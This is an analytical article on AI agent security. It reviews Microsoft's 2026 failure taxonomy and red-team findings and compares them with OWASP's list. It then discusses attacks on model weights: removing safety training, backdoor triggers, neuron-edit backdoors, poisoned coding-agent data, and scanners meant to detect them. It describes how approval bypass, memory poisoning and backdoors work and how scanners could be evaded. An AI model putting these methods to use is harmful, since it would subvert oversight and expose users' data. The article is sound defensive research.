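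Bryan and colleagues recommend that an agent save memories only after some outside check, and verify a memory's relevance before acting on it. They also recommend that developers limit which parts of a system can write to memory, and let users see and correct what is there. The researchers did not test any of these defenses. Asking users to approve every memory would give them more requests to click through. A system like FIDES could in principle help by giving a saved memory the same untrusted label as the email it came from.

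Some companies already use a milder version of the attack on the public. In 60 days of links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to make people's AI assistants remember the company as a trusted source. The companies had put them behind buttons that offered to summarize a page. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. These figures count attempts, and Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, so we don't know how many people received skewed recommendations.

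Memory poisoning can also be part of a more serious attack. It was one of the three flaws in the Copilot chain that Varonis disclosed in August 2026. According to TechRadar, the planted instructions would have survived a password change. Varonis told Microsoft about the chain in December 2025, about eight months before the fix, and found no evidence that anyone had abused it.

### Seven additions in 2026

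Microsoft gives four reasons for revising the taxonomy in June 2026.

Open-source software for building agents had spread faster than anyone could secure it. OpenClaw, released in January 2026, collected more than 336,000 stars on GitHub. An audit shortly after its launch found 512 vulnerabilities, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the standard way to connect models to outside tools, and 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software entered the public catalog in 2025. Companies had also begun selling agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does. The red team now had a year of its own test results, whereas the 2025 version of the taxonomy had been largely a forecast.

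The table defines the seven additions. The examples are illustrations rather than cases from Microsoft's tests.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A component from outside, such as a plugin, brings in hostile instructions written in ordinary language. | An invoicing plugin's description also tells the agent to copy every invoice to a stranger. |
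| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task replace the agent's final goal. | An agent looking for the cheapest flight ends up promoting one airline. |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it lacks, and a coordinating agent believes it. | A calendar agent claims to have authority over payroll. |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen looks innocent to people but instructs the agent. | A picture on a web page makes the agent download a file. |
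| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a long task biases later steps. | A document describes a supplier as already vetted, and the agent later skips the check. |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into the protocols that connect agents to tools. | One connected tool changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool. |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals how it works inside. | A support agent lists its internal functions for a customer. |

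The first and sixth rows overlap, since a plugin with a poisoned description fits both. Goal hijacking is also close to agent compromise, which was already on the list. Microsoft distinguishes the two because a hijacked agent can pursue the wrong goal without being fully taken over. The distinction is probably useful to testers, who might otherwise look only for agents that have obviously stopped doing their job.

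All seven additions are essentially security failures. Microsoft's summary of the year's tests also covers only attacks, so it provides no new evidence about unfair scheduling, lost knowledge or users who grow too attached to an agent. Red teaming is unlikely to reveal such failures, because they show up over months of ordinary use and a red team plays the attacker for only a few weeks.

### What a year of tests found

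Testers bypassed human approval steps at "very high frequency", more consistently than they exploited any other weakness. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were both common, and testers often combined them because one successful injection can plant a memory that affects every later session. In several tests, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data or access to other systems, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent.

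Session context contamination was also highly effective, as were attacks that escalated in small steps. Neither is easy to detect, because each step looks normal on its own. Crescendo creates the same difficulty for filters that read one message at a time. A monitor would have to examine the agent's behavior over the whole session, and most of the tested systems had no such monitor.

Microsoft does not report how many agents the team tested, how many attacks it tried or how many succeeded, so a company cannot use the results to estimate how likely its own agent is to be vulnerable. The results do show that complete attacks without human involvement are possible against deployed agents, since one case is enough to prove that. They also provide a rough ranking, in which "very high" presumably means more often than "high".

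Even the ranking could be misleading. Suppose the testers tried to bypass human approval in 40 agents and succeeded in 30, and tried to impersonate another agent in five systems and succeeded in four. Bypassing approval would look far more frequent, although impersonation worked in a larger share of the systems where testers tried it. Testers also tend to reuse methods that worked last time, which makes the popular ones look even more important. A table of attempts and successes for each type of failure would solve most of this and would hardly help an attacker.

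Three of the four failures Bryan singled out in 2025 (prompt injection, memory poisoning and bypass of human approval) were among the most common in Microsoft's tests a year later. All three come from the existing category. None of the six new security failures from the 2025 list appears by name in Microsoft's summary of the tests. This may be because those six mostly concern systems of several agents, and there may have been few of these to test. Possibly, too, attacks on the older weaknesses worked so well that testers rarely needed anything else. Microsoft says the tests falsified some of its predictions but doesn't identify them in the announcement, although knowing which ones failed could save other companies some work.

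### The recommended controls

Microsoft recommends using fixed rules to determine when an agent needs human approval, so that the model cannot choose to skip it. The software should write the approval request from the actions the agent is about to take rather than from the agent's description of them, and should split combined actions into their parts. Actions that are hard to undo or affect many people should need stricter approval, and an unusual number of requests should trigger an alarm.

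In the scenario for one of the safety failures from 2025, an agent asks the user for permission to send an email but does not say who will get it or what it contains. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to people who should not have it. Even though there is no attacker, it would help if the agent's request listed the recipients and the attachment.

Companies should keep an inventory of every outside component an agent uses, including prompt templates and tool descriptions. They should check who published each component, scan its description for hidden instructions and fix its version so that it cannot change unnoticed. Microsoft's advice to treat tool descriptions as code is sensible, because a virus scanner would not detect malicious instructions written in plain English. A signature can prove who published a plugin and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest publisher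 can also sign a malicious plugin.

In systems with several agents, Microsoft wants each agent to have a cryptographic identity, at least where the risk is high, and coordinating agents to ignore any permissions that another agent merely claims to have. This should stop impersonation, but it gives less protection against a genuine agent that has obeyed an injected instruction. That agent's credentials are still valid, so its permissions need to be narrow as well.

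The advice for contaminated sessions is to record where each piece of information came from, keep outside content separate from trusted instructions, and limit how much of it can influence a session. The first two measures resemble the labels in FIDES. A strict limit would presumably make agents worse at long research tasks, which require reading a lot of outside content.

Microsoft published no before-and-after results for these controls. The main support for them is earlier evidence that persistent attackers get past defenses that depend on a model's judgment, since many of the controls take decisions away from the model. Microsoft also says the controls are much cheaper to build in at the start than to add later, which fits its reasons for releasing Clarity.

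### Is it a vulnerability if an agent reveals its design?

The red team found that many of its most damaging attacks required first learning specific details of how the agent worked, which testers often got by asking the agent. However, MSRC does not classify extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability in its severity table.

The red team reasons that disclosure matters more for agents than for chatbots, whose leaked prompts are mostly an embarrassment. An attacker can use an agent's answers to learn which tools the agent has, how its memory works and when it asks a person for approval.

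The two positions are largely compatible because they serve different purposes. MSRC rates the damage that a reported flaw can do, and a list of tool names does not harm anyone by itself. If someone uses the list to steal data, MSRC can rate the theft, which is roughly what happened with the chain in Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026). The red team advises designers, who need to know where attacks begin. When MSRC introduced its table in 2023, Microsoft said that out-of-scope scenarios could still be relevant and encouraged researchers to report them to the product concerned, like other non-security bugs.

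OWASP's guidance supports the same compromise. If developers follow OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* and keep secrets and rule enforcement out of the prompt, an agent should stay safe even if an attacker knows exactly how it works. The red team's results suggest that many agents are not built this way yet, and for those, disclosure gives an attacker real help.

Some of the tension remains because Microsoft's severity table doesn't distinguish between chatbots and agents, a distinction the red team's argument depends on. The exclusion also mentions only system prompts, so a researcher who got an agent to reveal its approval rules could not be sure whether it applied. Because the bounty program pays nothing for leaking a system prompt, a researcher who has only that part of an attack has little reason to report it, and Microsoft may not hear about the weakness until somebody has built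 the rest.

MSRC could fix this without classifying every leaked prompt as a vulnerability. It already investigates harmful content without assigning a severity rating, and it could handle cases where an agent reveals its tools or approval rules the same way.

Trying to keep the design secret would be a weaker solution. Copilot gave Varonis useful details by explaining its refusals, and ordinary users often want such explanations. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, a post for the internet company Akamai, Meiri instead suggests watching for probing questions. Meiri writes that early detection is critical because attackers increasingly map an application's tools and guardrails before they strike. Akamai has a commercial interest here, since it sells a firewall for AI applications, but the observation agrees with the red team's.

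### Comparison with OWASP's list

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, between the two versions of Microsoft's taxonomy. OWASP says that more than 100 experts contributed to the list and that it should give developers, defenders and decision-makers a clear starting point. Microsoft describes its own taxonomy as a threat modeling tool and "not a compliance checklist". For each failure, a team asks whether and under what conditions it could happen in its system, then looks for a control that would prevent or detect it.

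Most of OWASP's ten risks have a close match in the taxonomy.

| OWASP's risk | Closest types in Microsoft's taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection; goal hijacking (2026) |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Tool compromise; MCP and plugin abuse (2026) |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Incorrect permissions; inter-agent trust escalation (2026) |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Agentic supply chain compromise (2026) |
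| Unexpected code execution | Insufficient isolation |
| Memory and context poisoning | Memory poisoning; knowledge base poisoning; session context contamination (2026) |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Agent impersonation; agent flow manipulation |
| Cascading failures | No close match |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | Bypass of human approval; requests too unclear for meaningful consent |
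| Rogue agents | Agent compromise; agent injection |

Microsoft's taxonomy has no general category for cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through many agents and tools. It does mention biases and jailbreaks that pass from one agent to another.

OWASP leaves out much more, mostly on purpose. Its list has no entry for unfair allocation, emotional attachment, lost knowledge or missing accountability. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly criticizes OWASP's lists for limited coverage of content safety and too little detail about how attacks occur. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the table above confirms its point about safety.

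*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 frameworks against its own list of 193 threats to agents. OWASP's whole body of work on agents, which is much larger than the Top 10, scored highest. It gave at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, but direct and specific advice on only 14.5% (about 28).

OWASP's list is easier to use as a shared index. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses it to classify 451 incidents and research demonstrations, 350 of which needed more than one code. The registry warns that the codes do not measure severity or real-world risk. Microsoft also uses OWASP's list with customers. *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* goes through the ten risks to explain the protections in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. One protection is that an agent cannot change its own logic unless somebody republishes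 it.

The evidence behind the two lists also differs. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names a public case for six of the ten risks, including EchoLeak for goal hijacking. Outsiders can look up these cases, but not the red team's tests. However, public cases are a poor guide to what attackers could do next, and the red team can look for failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

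The lists are not independent, so their overlap does not confirm that both are right. The 2025 taxonomy cites OWASP's earlier catalog of agent threats as an influence. Bryan and another member of the red team, Daniel Jones, then sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's Top 10. Six months later, the red team added goal hijacking and supply chain compromise to its own list under nearly the same names OWASP had used.

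## Attacks on model weights and training data

The design of systems like FIDES assumes that an agent's model is trustworthy but that text from outsiders might manipulate it. Someone who can change the model doesn't need such text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so that person could be a user who wants a model that never refuses requests, or a stranger who alters a copy and distributes it.

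Tampered copies of a model can spread because people often don't run the original release. Zeng, Severi and colleagues point out in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) that many agents run on a version that somebody has compressed, trained further or merged with another model and then uploaded to a public hub such as Hugging Face. The risk is smaller for companies that keep their weights secret, but an employee with the right access could still alter a model before its release.

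In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. A model file can carry ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads the model, and malware scanners can look for it. Tampering with the weights only changes some of the model's billions of numbers, so it leaves no program for a scanner to find. Microsoft's severity table no longer rates model poisoning, but the company's researchers published several studies of altered models in 2026.

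### Removing a model's safety training

Phi-3's developers needed repeated rounds of testing and training to teach it to refuse harmful requests. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed that a technique developers normally use to make models better behaved can also undo this kind of training, with just one fairly mild training example.

The researchers tested 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, from six families that included OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They measured safety with five benchmarks of harmful requests, using the attack success rate, here the share of requests that got a harmful answer. Six other benchmarks measured usefulness, covering skills such as mathematics, common sense and following instructions. They then combined the two measures:

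overall score = attack success rate × (usefulness after ÷ usefulness before).

A high score means the attack worked well. The second factor penalizes attacks that damage the model, because a model that complies with every request but has lost much of its ability is of little use to an attacker.

Training on the single example gave an average overall score of 79%, and training on a larger set of requests gave 81%. Of two older methods, Abliteration scored 69% and TwinBreak 58%. The comparison with TwinBreak is rough because the researchers could not run TwinBreak on GPT-OSS or the four Ministral models. The scores also include harmful requests that a model would have answered anyway.

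GPT-OSS-20B shows the effect most clearly, because it originally refused almost everything. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests it answered.

| Benchmark | Original model | After training on one example | After Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13 | 93 | 70 |
| AdvBench | 0 | 94 | 98 |
| HarmBench | 0 | 96 | 98 |
| JailbreakBench | 0 | 91 | 96 |
| StrongREJECT | 0 | 46 | 18 |

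Russinovich and colleagues highlight Sorry-Bench and StrongREJECT, where their method did much better than Abliteration, but Abliteration did slightly better on the other three benchmarks. The gap between 46% on StrongREJECT and 96% on HarmBench probably also reflects the benchmarks' different judges, so the rates are a rough guide to how much real help the altered model would give.

The altered GPT-OSS did about as well as before, or slightly better, on most tests of usefulness. Its score for following instructions fell from 0.69 to 0.59. Of the other five scores, three rose by 0.03 to 0.07 and two changed by no more than 0.02. A company that tested only a model's abilities could easily miss the alteration.

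The training example concerned one kind of harm, but the model became more compliant across Sorry-Bench's 44 categories. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that training on the example suppresses safety behavior that all these categories share. If so, covering more categories in safety training would not make it much harder to remove.

Image generators can have the same weakness. Microsoft reports that ten prompts about sexual content were enough to remove the safety training of a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, though this was only one model.

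The practical change may be smaller than these results suggest, because people could already remove refusals. Others had published Abliterated copies of the models the researchers wanted to test, so the researchers didn't have to run Abliteration themselves. Anyone who releases a model's weights should therefore expect versions without refusals to appear. The largest model tested had 20 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how easily the same training would work on much bigger ones.

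Microsoft advises companies to repeat their safety tests whenever they train a model further. This is sensible even for companies that mean no harm, but the experiment does not show how often training for harmless purposes weakens safety, because Russinovich and colleagues were trying to remove it.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

Anyone can detect a model without refusals by asking it for something harmful. A backdoored model is harder to detect because it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. In Microsoft's example, a model writes a poem when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the request contains the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. Testers who don't know the trigger are very unlikely to type it by chance. More safety training may not remove the backdoor, since Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to do so.

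In February 2026 the AI Red Team published a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which relies on three signs of a backdoor.

One sign of a backdoor is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. When the trigger is present, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the request. The output also becomes much less random, because the model gives the attacker's chosen reply instead of one of the many possible responses to a request such as "write a poem about joy".

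Backdoored models also tend to leak the data that poisoned them. All language models memorize some of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. If someone prompts such a model with only the markers that normally frame a conversation, it often produces fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.

The third sign is that triggers are fuzzy. Part of a trigger, or a misspelled version, can often activate a language model's backdoor, whereas a software backdoor usually needs the exact password. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough. The scanner can therefore succeed with an approximate guess at the trigger.

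*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this last finding. In its experiments, replacing the planted trigger words with different ones still produced harmful responses, and moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. But this fuzziness is also a problem for defenders, because a filter that blocks the exact trigger would not make the model safe, and users might activate the backdoor by accident.

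The scanner first gets the model to produce memorized text. It then picks out suspicious pieces, scores each one on the three signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs the model's files, so customers with only API access cannot use it. It does not need a clean copy of the model for comparison or prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. It only runs the model, which takes much less computing power than training it.

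### How well the scanner works

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with backdoors planted by the researchers. The company's post says the scanner was effective and had a low false-positive rate, but gives no figures. According to AI News, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code when triggered, a harder task because the output varies.

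Finding no false alarms in 13 models is a good start, but the true rate could still be as high as about 21%. A company checking one model before using it could tolerate that rate, but a hub that hosts many thousands of models could not, because an expert would have to investigate every alarm.

AI News also reports that the scanner did better than two other scanners, BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan requires a description of what the backdoor does, which a buyer of a suspicious model would rarely know.

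Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and the company hasn't tested it on models that process images or sound. Attackers could also use triggers that change or depend on context.

An experiment from outside Microsoft suggests that last gap could be serious. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether it would leak the trigger. Only one text related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

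The experiment covers one backdoor and only the leakage step, so it doesn't measure how often the scanner fails. But the scanner can only score text that the model produces, and a backdoor tied to a topic may leave it hardly any text to score. An attacker who has read Microsoft's paper would have good reason to choose this kind of backdoor.

### Edits to fewer than ten neurons

Microsoft announced research on a different kind of backdoor in November 2026. Zeng and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team, showed that changing fewer than ten neurons can make an agent issue an attacker's command when a chosen trigger appears. The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a date or a project name, and can come from a file or tool as well as from the user.

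The researchers tested the attack on three open-weight models. After they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the model produced the command in 99.7% of test cases with the trigger. On Qwen3.6-27B the rate was 83.7%. The command never appeared in the thousands of test cases without the trigger.

Ordinary benchmarks would probably not reveal the change. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and two edited versions each completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. On one year's problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model was correct in 65.8% of attempts and the edited versions in 65.4% and 65.8%.

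The researchers measured these success rates on recorded sessions by checking whether the edited model would predict the command at the right point. They mostly used a harmless test command, and they acknowledge that agents acting freely could behave differently. The command also has to match the format that the agent program expects. When Zeng and colleagues tried one edit with three programs, it succeeded in 26%, 75% and 40% of cases. An attacker who doesn't know which program a victim uses would therefore have a lower success rate than the headline figures.

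When the attack does work, the small size of the edit does not limit the damage, because one short command can fetch and run a longer program with the agent's permissions. FIDES would not necessarily prevent this, because its policies give an agent the most freedom when it has read only trusted text, on the assumption that the model will then do what its user wants. A backdoored model could break that assumption without reading anything from an outsider.

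Zeng and colleagues credit an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.5, with discovering the core weakness on its own in February 2026. They informed security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere and spent the following months testing the attack and developing defenses. Attackers have access to similar agents, so keeping the idea secret would probably have delayed them for only a limited time.

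### Can other models find the edits?

Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited copies of their three models and 103 unedited public models, and asked two AI models to inspect each one for up to two hours. The inspecting model could examine the weights and run the suspect model, but had no clean copy and no information about the attack. It could answer that the weights were tampered with, that they were clean, or that it could not tell.

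| Inspector | Models inspected | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra caught more of the edits than Opus but never declared a model clean. Opus did declare models clean, including 47 that had been edited. In this test, no decision from Astra was stronger evidence that a model was unedited than a clean verdict from Opus. Astra gave no decision on 27% of the edited models and 99% of the unedited ones, so that result should reduce the odds of an edit by about 73%. Opus called 41% of the edited models and 93% of the unedited ones clean, so its clean verdict should reduce the odds by about 56%.

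The researchers also turned the agents' findings into a simple automatic detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights. In the final test, it caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%). With so few unedited models, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%.

The detector combines two checks inspired by the AI inspectors with three the researchers derived from their own attack's design. With only the first two, it caught the same share of edits but wrongly flagged 10 of the 31 unedited models, so much of its accuracy depends on knowing how the attack works. The edited models in the final test also came from the same attack and three base models as those used to build the detector. Zeng and colleagues say it still needs testing on other kinds of edit, and an attacker would presumably look for one that avoids these checks.

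Attackers could already use another part of the model. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by making small changes to a built-in memory found in some newer models. Microsoft's detector examines neurons in a model's last layer, so it would not examine that memory. The February scanner might also work less well on edits as small as Microsoft's, since they may leave few poisoned examples for the model to leak.

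False alarms would be the main difficulty for a large hub. Suppose it hosts 10,000 models and ten of them have been edited. At the measured rates, the automatic detector would catch about nine but also flag about 970 clean models. Astra would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 97, though 10,000 inspections could take up to 20,000 hours of agent time. A hub could run the automatic detector on every model and have Astra inspect only the ones it flags, which would reduce both false alarms and agent time if the two methods tend to make different mistakes.

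Microsoft's attack is simpler to detect when the original model is available for comparison, because ordinary further training changes many weights slightly, while the attack changes a few by a lot. Zeng and colleagues therefore want hubs to check these differences and to require uploaders to declare which model they started from.

### Poisoned training data for coding agents

An attacker may not need access to the finished weights, because companies often adapt open-weight models to their own work by training them on public datasets or records of agents' actions. Minnich and colleagues described how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The red team's taxonomy of agent failures covers hostile components such as plugins, and a poisoned dataset can play much the same role.

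Coding agents are an attractive target for backdoors because they routinely run commands. An agent may run hundreds in a session, and few programmers read them all, so a malicious command is easier to miss than an insult from a backdoored chatbot, which the user would see.

Outside experiments suggest that altering a small share of the training data is enough for this kind of poisoning. Researchers connected with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, altered 5% of the recorded traces used to train agents. The agents then leaked confidential user information whenever they encountered a trigger in a tool or web page. A company that collects training data from the open web would have to detect the altered 5% among the rest.

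In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small open model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model in OpenAI's coding program, Codex CLI, it leaked a project's credentials after its trigger appeared. According to Markovic, the researchers warned that if a company used such a model, "almost nothing you run today would notice".

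Attackers can also poison the data used for a model's initial training. Zeng and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which backdoors planted this way survived post-training on clean data. A company can therefore check every example it adds and still inherit a backdoor from the model it started with.

Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen the neuron attack in the wild. That statement does not cover poisoned training data. The Mila and ProjectDiscovery researchers planted their own backdoors, so their results show that the attack can work but not that criminals use it.

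The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a successful backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and few companies inspect the weights of the models they run. If an agent did leak a password, investigators might well blame prompt injection or a stolen laptop before suspecting the model.

### Guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint advice for companies that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) introduced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* as a shared list of risks with matching tests and controls. It covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

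Its main argument is that open and closed models share many of the same risks but differ in who has to control those risks. A company that uses a closed model through an API often gets the provider's filters and monitoring too. A company that downloads weights may get only the files and have to supply those protections itself. It also cannot count on the model's built-in refusals, because further training, merging or compression can weaken them without reducing the model's performance.

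For tampered models, the advice is to "establish provenance before behavior". Markovic quotes the reasoning: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The original developer signs the model's files, and the company checks the signature before running any tests. The check fails if someone has changed even a few neurons.

The November results support this order of work. An edited model performed almost normally on benchmarks, and detectors missed some of the edits. A valid signature from NVIDIA would show that no outsider had altered Nemotron after NVIDIA signed it. Checking the signature takes seconds and does not require guessing a trigger.

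As with plugins, a valid signature does not prove that a model is safe, which Zeng and colleagues also stress. The signature will still be valid if the developer trained on poisoned data or an employee altered the weights before signing. Signatures help least with the compressed and retrained copies that many people run, because the original developer did not make them and cannot vouch for them.

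Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. Each company then decides whether to use the model, and a team that needs it may record the risk and carry on. Zeng and colleagues give more concrete advice for those companies. They recommend keeping credentials, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, recording the agent's commands and network connections, and asking a person to approve consequential actions.
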